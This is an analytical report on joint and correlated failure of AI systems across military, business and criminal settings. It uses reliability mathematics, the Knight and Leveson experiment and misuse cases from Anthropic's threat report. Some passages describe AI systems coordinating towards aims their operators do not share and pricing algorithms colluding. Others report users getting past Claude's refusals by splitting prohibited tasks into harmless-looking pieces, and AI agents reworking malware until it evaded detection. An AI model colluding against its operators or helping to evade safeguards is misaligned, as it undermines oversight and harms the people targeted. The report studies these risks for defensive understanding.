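# Correlated and coordinated failure of AI systems deployed across military, civilian and criminal uses

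## Why might many AI systems be more dangerous than one?

Writing about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly dealt with a single system. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described the stereotype of a hostile machine that surprises its makers and soon gains power over everyone else. Films such as *WarGames* and *The Terminator* connect that machine to nuclear missiles. In a joint failure, many AI systems used by armies, companies, public services and criminals go wrong in the same period, which can happen even if none is especially powerful or hostile.

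The usual reply to the fear of a single AI that can launch devastating weapons is that nobody has to build one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says "don't give computers the capability to launch devastating weapons". *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) makes a fuller case. US defence legislation for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Singer gives most weight to the political argument that leaders of every kind of state keep their gravest decision for themselves. The reply looks right on the narrow question of who launches.

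It leaves AI almost everywhere else. Singer describes armed forces that are quickly adopting AI for logistics, medicine, targeting and deception, and argues that this makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems can already raise the risk, because they can magnify the blind spots of human judgement and flood leaders with information during a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls for risk assessments to cover the sensors, intelligence systems and computer networks around nuclear command, and even seemingly unrelated applications. AI is spreading even more widely outside the armed forces. Bob Latiff, a retired US Air Force general quoted by PC Gamer from a Wired report, compares AI to electricity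 and expects it to "find its way into everything".

If AI is used in many settings, keeping it out of one of them, even the most dangerous, does not remove the danger. The systems in the other settings can still fail together, and the damage can spread to the setting without AI.

The reasoning is older than today's AI. Reliability engineers found that backup equipment protects far less than the number of units suggests when one fire or maintenance error can disable them all. Computer security researchers later worried about most machines running the same software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI, where errors that would have stayed individual become systemic when many decision-makers rely on one model. Writing on AI takeover added related concerns, including Christiano's scenario in which automated systems break down and society cannot recover. *Today's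 AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, a Stanford security research centre, likens AI to a nuclear winter, which would disrupt global systems in slow and tangled ways, and finds the comparison with a sudden nuclear war misleading.

### Base models, instances and deployments

A *base model* is a large trained AI model that many products and services run on. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, and a model can have millions of instances running at once. A *deployment* is a model set up for a particular use, with its own instructions, tools, permissions and users. A hospital's note-taking assistant, a bank's fraud checker and a swindler's letter-writing tool may be three deployments of one base model, each with thousands of instances.

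AI systems built on the same model can share its flaws, but the consequences of a flaw depend on how each system is used. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes both points about insurers. An insurer that switches vendors may be no safer, because both vendors may use the same underlying model. Yet one error in that model can have quite different financial results for insurers that cover different risks, train the model further in different ways and add different calculations of their own. A shared model therefore does not by itself establish that insurers will make identical decisions.

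*Concentration* means that many users depend on a few suppliers of models, chips or cloud services. A *monoculture* is a population of systems so alike that most of them share the same weakness. A concentrated market can be less of a monoculture if a supplier sells several different models, and rival companies can still create a monoculture by training models that make the same mistakes.

### The premises

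A *fallback* is the person, older system or manual procedure that takes over when an AI system fails.

1. AI systems already work in many settings at once, among them war, business, public services and crime.
2. These deployments share causes of failure.
3. A joint failure does more harm than the same failures would do if they came one at a time.
4. The fallbacks have gone, or they fail in the same period.
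5. Therefore the risk from all the deployments together is greater than the sum of the risks that an assessor would find by examining each one alone.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step in a chain like this does not support the next. Here, some steps have stronger evidence than others.

Wide use is the easiest premise to establish, since contracts, user surveys and reports of AI-assisted crime all provide evidence about it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education that affect billions of users. However, wide use does not establish dependence. A model that drafts holiday notices can fail without much consequence, so measuring dependence means counting the tasks that would stop or go badly wrong if a model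 failed and no one was ready to step in.

Researchers can test for shared causes by giving many models the same tasks and counting how often they fail together. They can also use records of outages and security flaws. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether this pattern holds elsewhere. If it does, buying from more suppliers will protect less against shared failures than one would expect.

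The extra harm of a joint failure is harder to observe, and most of the evidence comes from power cuts, bank runs and cyberattacks. Applying it to AI is extrapolation, but the mechanism is familiar. A hospital whose computers are down can send patients to another hospital, unless every hospital in the region has the same problem. Similarly, an insurer that could pay ten thousand claims over ten years may go bankrupt if they all arrive in one week. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents (systems that take actions with little or no supervision), predicts higher premiums and capital requirements if insurers cannot control such clustered losses. It also reports that, as of July 2026, attacks that could disable or degrade nearly all agents at once existed only as demonstrations, and none had caused a major loss.

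Judging the fallbacks for when AI systems fail requires evidence on whether staff can still do the work by hand, how organisations cope during outages, and whether AI checkers catch the errors of other AI systems. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most application developers keep a backup ready with a second provider. This helps in an outage but does little when a model keeps running and produces plausible wrong results, a common way for agents to fail, because nothing prompts the switch. AI checkers can also fail together with the systems they check. Security testing protects software because its stages seldom miss the same thing, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that this protection shrinks when generative models write, defend and test the code, because the three stages then share an origin and their failures correlate.

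The four premises, if true, support only the conclusion that a group of AI systems is more dangerous than its individual members. To conclude that joint failure is also a greater danger than one very powerful system in the wrong place, a reader would need an estimate of each risk, and no reliable estimate of either exists.

### Three routes to a joint failure

*Joint failure* means that many deployments fail in the same period, for any reason, including coincidence. *Correlated failure* is joint failure that happens more often than it would if each deployment failed independently. It can arise in three ways, which are easiest to see in an example without computers. Suppose that half of a bus company's drivers are missing one morning.

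- They may all have eaten the same bad fish in the canteen. This is a *common cause*: one fault, input, attack or decision that makes many deployments fail directly.
- Two drivers may have fallen ill last week, after which their colleagues covered the extra shifts, wore themselves out and fell ill in turn. This is a *cascade*: failure passes from one system to the next, so that later systems fail because earlier ones did.
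- The drivers may have agreed to stay at home until the company raises their pay. The AI counterpart is *coordinated failure*, which happens because AI systems act together towards an aim their operators do not share.

The buses stand idle in each case, but a new cook will not end a strike.

Published classifications divide these failures slightly differently. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes whether failures in a fleet of agents on one base model are independent, move together or spread. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* separates single points of failure, such as a cloud provider, from outside triggers, such as a court ruling that exposes every company using AI to new claims. This report counts both as common causes. The paper's remaining category, systemic risk from interaction among agents, covers both cascades and coordination.

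Cascades and common-cause failures need different remedies. When systems fail together because their models share a flaw, using a mix of dissimilar models reduces the risk. In a cascade, one system's error spreads to another that relies on its output. An ordering system that receives a false stock figure will order the wrong goods even if the forecasting system that produced the figure runs on a completely different model. A check or delay between the two systems helps more in this case than using different models. The two kinds of failure can also combine, since a misleading input that gets past one model will more easily get past a copy of it.

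Anyone who mistakes a common cause for coordination attributes a shared aim to systems that may have none. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. For example, a thousand trading agents might sell in the same second because they all read the same false headline.

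The German petrol market shows how researchers try to distinguish coordinated behaviour from correlated behaviour. Filling stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. A general price rise could simply reflect more expensive wholesale fuel, so researchers measured margins above regional wholesale prices. They found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. Shared mistakes among models from rival companies, however, are not evidence that those models would conspire.

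Coordinated failure is also easy to confuse with "coordination failure", which *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses to mean nearly the opposite, agents working at cross-purposes.

### More failures, or failures at the same time

People discussing widespread AI often conflate two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that more deployments mean more places where something can fail, and the second is that similar deployments fail at the same time. Bengio and colleagues make both claims. They say that wider adoption has added potential points of failure, and that a fault in one model can reach every application that depends on it.

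If 100 deployed AI systems each fail on one day in 100, an average of one fails per day, however similar they are. But the more their failures coincide, the fewer days have failures and the more systems fail on each of those days. If they fail independently, at least one fails on about 63% of days, and more than four fail on the same day roughly once a year. If they are identical copies that always fail together, none fail on 99 days in 100, and all 100 fail on the remaining day.

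The third premise determines whether that is a bad trade. If harm is proportional to the number of deployments that are down, the two arrangements do equal harm in the long run. If harm grows with the square of that number, the copies do about fifty times as much harm.

Real systems lie between these extremes, and two numbers help to place them. *Error correlation* (ρ) measures the extent to which two systems fail on the same occasions, and is 0 for independent systems and 1 for identical ones. The *common-cause share* (β) is the fraction of a system's failures that come from causes affecting all similar systems at once. Any of the three routes can produce a high ρ, but β covers only common causes.

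A shared weakness also needs a shared trigger to cause simultaneous failures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists two pre-AI cases under single points of failure that differ in this respect. Every Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control program, MCAS, that relied on one sensor, but each aircraft had its own sensor, and the two fatal crashes came more than four months apart. KFC's restaurants all relied on the same depot, so they ran short of chicken together when its deliveries broke down. AI deployments that all send their requests to one provider's servers could fail together in the same way, while those that meet a misleading input on different days would be more likely to fail separately, as the aircraft did.

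Sharing a model can also make defects easier to fix. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* observes that when a provider corrects a defect, every insurer that adopts the new version benefits. If insurers used a hundred separate models, each might need its own repair. Variety can therefore make simultaneous failure less likely but still leave more failures in total.

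## Where is AI already in use, and how much do these uses share?

By late 2026 armed forces, government offices, businesses and criminals all used AI, and many of them bought or stole it from the same few companies. Whether these uses can fail from the same cause depends on what each deployment runs on. Two deployments can share a base model, the servers that run it, or the ordinary software around it, though some share nothing.

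### The nuclear enterprise

Handling launch orders is a small part of the work of nuclear forces, which also use radars and satellites to watch for missiles, judge an adversary's intentions, plan, communicate and maintain old equipment. AI is already used in several of these tasks, but governments disclose little about where. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's September 2026 article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, without naming a particular system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds maintaining the warhead stockpile and some components of command and communications.

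More is publicly known about early warning. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), US systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically and leave interpretation to human operators. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. By September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and look for connections that analysts might miss. Both are development projects, and neither shows that officers already rely on AI to decide which alarms are real.

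Military officers quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* hope that AI will speed up decisions, route orders securely and help with intelligence and maintenance, while humans keep the decision to use the weapons. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported in August 2026 that data on the ageing Minuteman III missiles sits in 60 disconnected systems, and that the US Air Force wants a single AI interface to all of them. This would make maintenance easier, but all 60 systems would then share a component, whereas now a fault in one does not easily reach the rest.

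Other nuclear equipment predates today's AI and has little connection to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the hardened satellites that carry nuclear communications, the first of which the United States launched in 2010. Conventional forces also use these satellites, but a fault in a commercial chatbot has no obvious way to affect the satellites.

### Drones and other weapons

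A drone that loses its radio link cannot use a large model in a data centre, so its AI has to run on board to keep working. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes one such design. A small Russian team used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Each drone was to carry a small language model that chose between attacking, observing and returning to base, and a vision program to steer it to its target. The team trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine. The design let the drones select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval.

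The developers tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the drones ever flew. Anthropic judged the developers to be freelancers and could not verify their claims of state funding.

In another case from the report, hackers whom Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, ran a campaign aimed chiefly at Ukraine and at companies that supply military drones. They stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system, then spent several days working out its design, parts and suppliers. Such vision systems are specialised products with their own supply chains. A flaw in one would affect every drone that carries it, but not necessarily a chatbot or a drone with a different system.

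In the 2026 war with Iran, the best-documented uses of AI were in intelligence work before a strike. The US military used it to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which greatly shortened the process, according to Agahi. An Iran-linked user used Claude to help compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces in the region from public photographs, ship transponder data and satellite imagery. Anthropic banned the account and does not report that an attack followed.

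A base model can also help write a weapon's software without being needed to run it. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, building on an open-source autopilot. The group fired one guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why. By the time Anthropic banned the group, it had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. A breakdown at Anthropic would therefore have delayed the programmers without affecting any finished weapon, but any mistakes Claude had made in the code would have remained.

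### Chatbots in the armed forces and government

The US Department of Defense opened a chatbot platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, counted 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million the following June (DefenseScoop, 2026). At the end of August the department put the figure at 1.7 million, out of a workforce of 3 million (Fortune, 2026).

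The platform began with a version of Google's Gemini. It added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August, so staff can get "a first, second and third opinion" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The OpenAI version, ChatGPT Mil, is for unclassified documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

These figures are counts of users, some of whom may hardly need the tool. One official interviewed in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) refuses to look at any work that staff have not run through AI at least once. Another complained that GenAI.mil could not build agents or work inside an email inbox. That official pays for Claude at home and said 20 minutes of work there equals four hours on government systems, so losing GenAI.mil would probably have little effect on them.

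The military used a different supplier's model, Claude, on classified networks. Its uses there included the Maven Smart System, a data platform from the software company Palantir that sorts and analyses intelligence. Civilian agencies also used Claude, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Energy.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but in early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026).

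The US military kept using Claude for months after a federal ban, and reportedly used it in the war against Iran (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving those operations to another model (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). The department had finished about two-thirds of the move by June and about 90% by September. It had planned to stop using Claude by the end of August but didn't stop until October. The move was delayed because Claude was in several systems, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

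According to Scientific American, replacing a model is slow because engineers have to remove each connection to the old one separately, and the new one must pass security reviews before it is used on a classified system. Even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. Operators also have to adjust, because each model fails in its own ways and they are used to how the old one behaves.

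Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that regardless of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". He presumably meant the classified systems, since GenAI.mil had used Gemini from the start. He worried that a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors and leave soldiers with a second-rate tool. Relying on one supplier is also risky because the supplier and the customer may fall out, as they did in this dispute.

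It is less clear that the dependence did any harm. In *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the replacement had no operational impact. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. Both men had an interest in saying that the change went smoothly. Even if they are right, the military kept Claude running while it installed the alternatives, so nobody had to manage suddenly without a model. The episode is good evidence of how long a planned replacement takes, but it is little evidence of how the Pentagon would cope with a sudden outage.

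The ban also reached well beyond the armed forces. According to MeriTalk, eight other agencies, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, issued final orders to end their use of Anthropic's products. A dispute over surveillance and weapons thus changed which software housing regulators could use. The ban was a common cause of disruption across these agencies, but it came with enough notice to prevent most of the damage.

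The legal outcome was still unsettled in the autumn. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate case, upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Vincent reported in October that seventeen former officials had then asked that court to reconsider.

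### Business and consumer products

Civilian use is far larger. The *International AI Safety Report*, published by Bengio and colleagues in early 2026, estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. It also found that many applications are built on a few models, which is the best general evidence of concentration, though not of dependence.

Businesses also share the software that connects them to models. LiteLLM, for example, lets an application send requests to models from many companies. Anthropic found that several attackers had broken into AI services through the services' LiteLLM installations and stolen the keys that gave them access to models.

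Using several models does not remove this kind of exposure. One AI vendor had spread its work over different base models, but a single break-in compromised its access to all of them. Russian-speaking criminals tricked its automated testing system into handing over the vendor's keys to several model providers. From the same infrastructure, they then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, using one method that had already worked, with slight changes each time.

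Ordinary online software creates similar links between companies that may never have heard of each other. In another case, criminals broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, regardless of which AI models those customers used.

### Crime and state hacking

According to an analysis by Anthropic, the company banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its separate September threat report describes the most notable cases of misuse, ranging from fraud and propaganda to biology and weapons. The offenders used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs.

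Many of the hacking operations succeeded at least in part. The hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations and stole email from at least eight. They also took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Their AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and rebuilt it until the products could not. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. In one of the group's thefts, AI agents did nearly all of the work.

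The operators did not need expertise or a large organisation. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into the systems of an education company and a retailer, and had obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A single French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

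Other attempts failed, or Claude refused to help. The criminals who attacked the thirty AI companies wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying tools, but the user had more success after breaking the work into smaller tasks.

Some users needed Claude for only part of the work. A consultant in Mali used it to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. A Chinese researcher used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defences and connected the software to a model on an internal network.

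Anthropic's report gives unusually direct evidence of what offenders asked an AI to do, but much weaker evidence of how much crime depends on Claude, because the company sees only its own customers and chose the most striking cases. Even the offenders may not know which model they are using. One group sold what it called cheap access to Claude and secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. When Claude refused requests, another reseller sent them to models with looser safeguards. Counting customers by the product they think they bought could therefore make two deployments look alike when they use different models, or hide a model that they share.

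### What the uses have in common

Military, civilian and criminal users all used Claude models within the same few months, and some of these users were enemies. US forces used Claude in the war against Iran, and an Iran-linked user relied on it to study US ships. The table compares the main settings, as far as public sources allow.

| Setting | Base models | Where they run | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
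| Missile warning and nuclear communications | None known to be shared with civilian users | Dedicated military equipment | Specialised systems, many of them old |
| Military intelligence and targeting | Claude until 2026; now ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini | Classified networks | Palantir's Maven |
| Military office work | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | Secure government platform | GenAI.mil |
| Attack drones | Small models built for the task | On the drone | Vision systems, flight-control software |
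| Business and consumer products | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and others | Mostly the providers' public services | LiteLLM and other connecting software; online business software |
| Crime and state hacking | Claude and others, including local models | Public services, sometimes through stolen keys; private machines | Open-source attack tools |

Four of the six settings use models from the same families, but far fewer share the machines that run them. A flaw in a model could therefore affect more settings than an outage at its provider. If a provider's public service went down, the businesses and criminals who use it would lose access, while a copy on a classified network might keep running. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to the models in national security systems. That separation should protect those copies from some faults in the public service, but it could also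 delay repairs, since someone would have to install a corrected version separately.

Models in the same family also have less in common than copies of one model. Haiku and Opus differ in size and ability, but they may still share weaknesses. The Yemeni group and the Iranian maker of spying tools, who had no reported connection, both got past Claude's safeguards by splitting prohibited work into pieces that looked harmless. This is evidence that unrelated users can exploit the same weakness, but not yet of joint failure, because nothing suggests that they exploited it at the same time or that other deployments stopped working as a result.

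Drones are the best evidence that not all AI now depends on a few models. The small vision program on a drone may share no base model, server or supplier with an office chatbot. The hardened satellites used for nuclear communications are also separate from consumer AI. Anyone who includes these systems in an argument about joint failure has to explain how a problem elsewhere would affect them, for example through bad intelligence or a human decision.

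The Pentagon's new arrangement reduces its dependence on any one company, so a single fault is less likely to stop all its AI work. But it does not make military AI more separate from civilian AI, because the three main replacements for Claude all come from model families that the public also uses. A serious flaw in Gemini would once have left most of the Pentagon's classified AI work untouched, but now it could affect part of that work, as could a flaw in ChatGPT or Grok.

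## How does correlation change the odds of a joint failure?

Suppose that 1,000 deployments each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, 10 fail per year, whether or not their failures are correlated. Correlation changes how far the number of failures in a single year is likely to be from 10.

### How much the number of failures varies

For n deployments that each fail with probability p, where every pair has error correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is:

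np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical year lies from the average. If the 1,000 deployments fail independently, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 3. Nearly every year then has between 4 and 16 failures, and fewer than two years in a thousand have more than 20. If ρ is 0.1, the term in square brackets rises from 1 to about 101, and the standard deviation rises to about 32. Such a small correlation has a large effect because 1,000 deployments form almost half a million pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance.

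Another way to express this is the effective number of independent systems:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ρ at 0.1, the effective number of independent deployments is about 10, so the share that fails varies from year to year as much as it would among ten independent deployments. Adding more deployments hardly reduces this variation. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a million deployments with the same correlation would count as about ten.

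The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and some measured correlations are far higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies. At that level, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

### One cause that disables everything

A single value of ρ does not determine how many deployments will fail together. The beta-factor model, which reliability engineers often use, explicitly assumes that a share β of failures are common-cause failures that disable every system at once, and that every other failure affects only one system.

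With β at 0.1, each deployment has a 0.1% chance per year of failing from the common cause and a 0.9% chance of failing alone. All 1,000 therefore fail together about once in a thousand years. In the other years about nine fail, much as if the systems were independent. There is a 98% chance that twenty years will pass without a joint failure, so such a record is weak evidence that β is low.

Suppose instead that the 1,000 deployments consist of ten independent groups, each with 100 identical copies. The average correlation between pairs (just under 0.1) and the standard deviation are almost exactly the same as in the beta-factor example. But in nine years out of ten nothing fails, in most of the remaining years 100 deployments fail, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is negligible. Estimating the risk of a total failure therefore requires knowing whether any single cause can reach every deployment.

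### Why extra checks can add so little

The same arithmetic applies to safety checks. Suppose five AI systems check the work of each deployment, and each misses 1% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all five miss only one error in ten billion. If β is 0.1, all five miss about one in a thousand, which is ten million times as many.

With a β of 0.1, checks beyond the second add almost nothing. Two checks together miss 0.108% of errors, and five miss 0.1%. Reducing β to 0.01 would help far more, since the five checks would then together miss about 0.01%.

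Checks can also fail together without a common fault, because some errors are harder to spot than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses a formula in the tradition of the reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee. For two checks, the chance that both miss an error equals the product of their separate miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when both checks tend to miss the same errors.

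Suppose that one error in a hundred is hard to catch, and that each check misses half of these hard errors and about 0.5% of the others. Each check then misses about 1% of errors overall. But about 0.25% of errors get past both of two checks, 25 times as many as would if the checks failed independently. Adding more checks still helps, because each one catches half of the hard errors that the others missed.

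### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1970s engineers proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. The calculated benefit depended on the teams making unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

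Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other and accepted a version only after it had passed 200 test cases. They then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

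Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst gave correct results 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have coincided on only about 126. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. The shared mistakes appeared at both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. One such mistake, made by four programmers, was to assume that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not always true when a computer rounds its numbers.

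Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the voting method, and his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were at least as reliable as those in the critics' own studies that had published failure rates. They also cited a NASA experiment in which 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, again did not fail independently.

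Knight and Leveson's data show that voting helps even when failures are correlated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that letting three versions vote made failures about 19 times rarer on average than using one. Independent failures at the same rates would have made them more than 600 times rarer. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated the safety of the three-version system.

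In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used the original specification and accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents running on models from several companies. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Having programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

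The worst trios still failed 419 times. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical error, and when two members of a trio share an error, they outvote the third. Knight and Leveson's students and these AI agents worked on a single small problem, so neither experiment gives a value of ρ or β for AI in general. But both show that writing programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent.

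### When correlation helps

Correlation can reduce the risk of disaster when a single failure is enough to cause one. Suppose that the 1,000 deployments all hold the same secret, such as the design of a weapon, and that a failure means leaking it. The first leak is a disaster, and further leaks do no more harm. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 99.996% if the deployments fail independently, but 1% if their failures are perfectly correlated.

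The table compares the four arrangements. On average about ten deployments fail per year in each of them.

| How the 1,000 deployments fail | Standard deviation | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail | Average harm if harm is the square of the number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3 | 99.996% | Negligible | 110 |
| Partly from one common cause (β = 0.1) | 31 | 99.99% | 0.1% | 1,090 |
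| In ten groups of 100 identical copies | 31 | 9.6% | Negligible | 1,090 |
| All together | 99 | 1% | 1% | 10,000 |

If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, even a correlation of about 0.1 makes the average harm ten times as large as it would be if failures were independent. If the first failure does most of the damage, as when a secret leaks, correlation reduces the average harm. If every failure does equal damage, correlation doesn't change the average. The argument that correlated AI is especially dangerous therefore holds only if harm grows faster than the number of failures.

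Harm often grows this way when repair crews or reserves are limited. If technicians can restore 50 deployments a year, independent failures will practically never overwhelm them. The common cause will do so about once in a thousand years, and the ten groups almost once in ten years. If the technicians can restore 500, the ten groups will hardly ever overwhelm them, but the common cause will still do so about once in a thousand years. Which arrangement is worse therefore depends on repair capacity, even though ρ is the same in both.

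### The dispute over software monoculture

Computer security experts argued about these two kinds of harm long before today's AI. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance endangered society. Windows made up 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, so one flaw could expose nearly every personal computer.

Geer and colleagues argued that an attack threatens a whole society only if it hits something unique and indispensable, such as airport flight control, or spreads uncontrollably from machine to machine, as the Nimda and Slammer worms had done. In the terms used here, a worm combines a shared weakness with a cascade. Governments can protect a unique target by spending enough on it. Spare machines protect well against random faults, but not against a worm that can infect the spares too. Geer and colleagues therefore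 wanted a mix of operating systems.

One objection was cost. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a published exchange about the paper, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft because this makes them cheaper to buy, run and maintain, even though a design defect could then ground the fleet.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the paper, later found three flaws in it. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) notes that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought that one system set up by experts is safer than two set up by people who know each of them less well. Finally, two or three systems provide little of the diversity found in nature, and they give an attacker more ways in, since a flaw in any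 of them may be enough. Schneier still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought it more important to protect the systems already in use.

The US Air Force faced the same choice when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider held a workshop on the plan in 2007, and their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), recommended going ahead. Attackers were believed to rely mostly on mistakes in how computers were set up. If every machine is different, some will almost certainly have such mistakes, and one compromised machine can expose the network around it. Experts can check a single standard setup far more carefully.

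The report also warned that attackers would then turn to flaws in the shared software, a problem that a monoculture makes worse. It therefore recommended software that automatically varies some internal details, such as where each computer stores data in memory, so that an attack that works on one machine may fail on the next. The variation often turns a successful break-in into a crash, which is a drawback for armed forces because a commander may need the computer to keep running.

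The disagreement is partly about which kind of attack matters most. Bad settings resemble the leaked secret, where one failure is enough to cause harm and similarity helps. Worms resemble the overwhelmed technicians. The same AI deployments could face both, so making them more diverse might reduce the risk from worms but increase the risk from bad settings.

### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

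*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an unusual event. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm. The human evaluators make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available.

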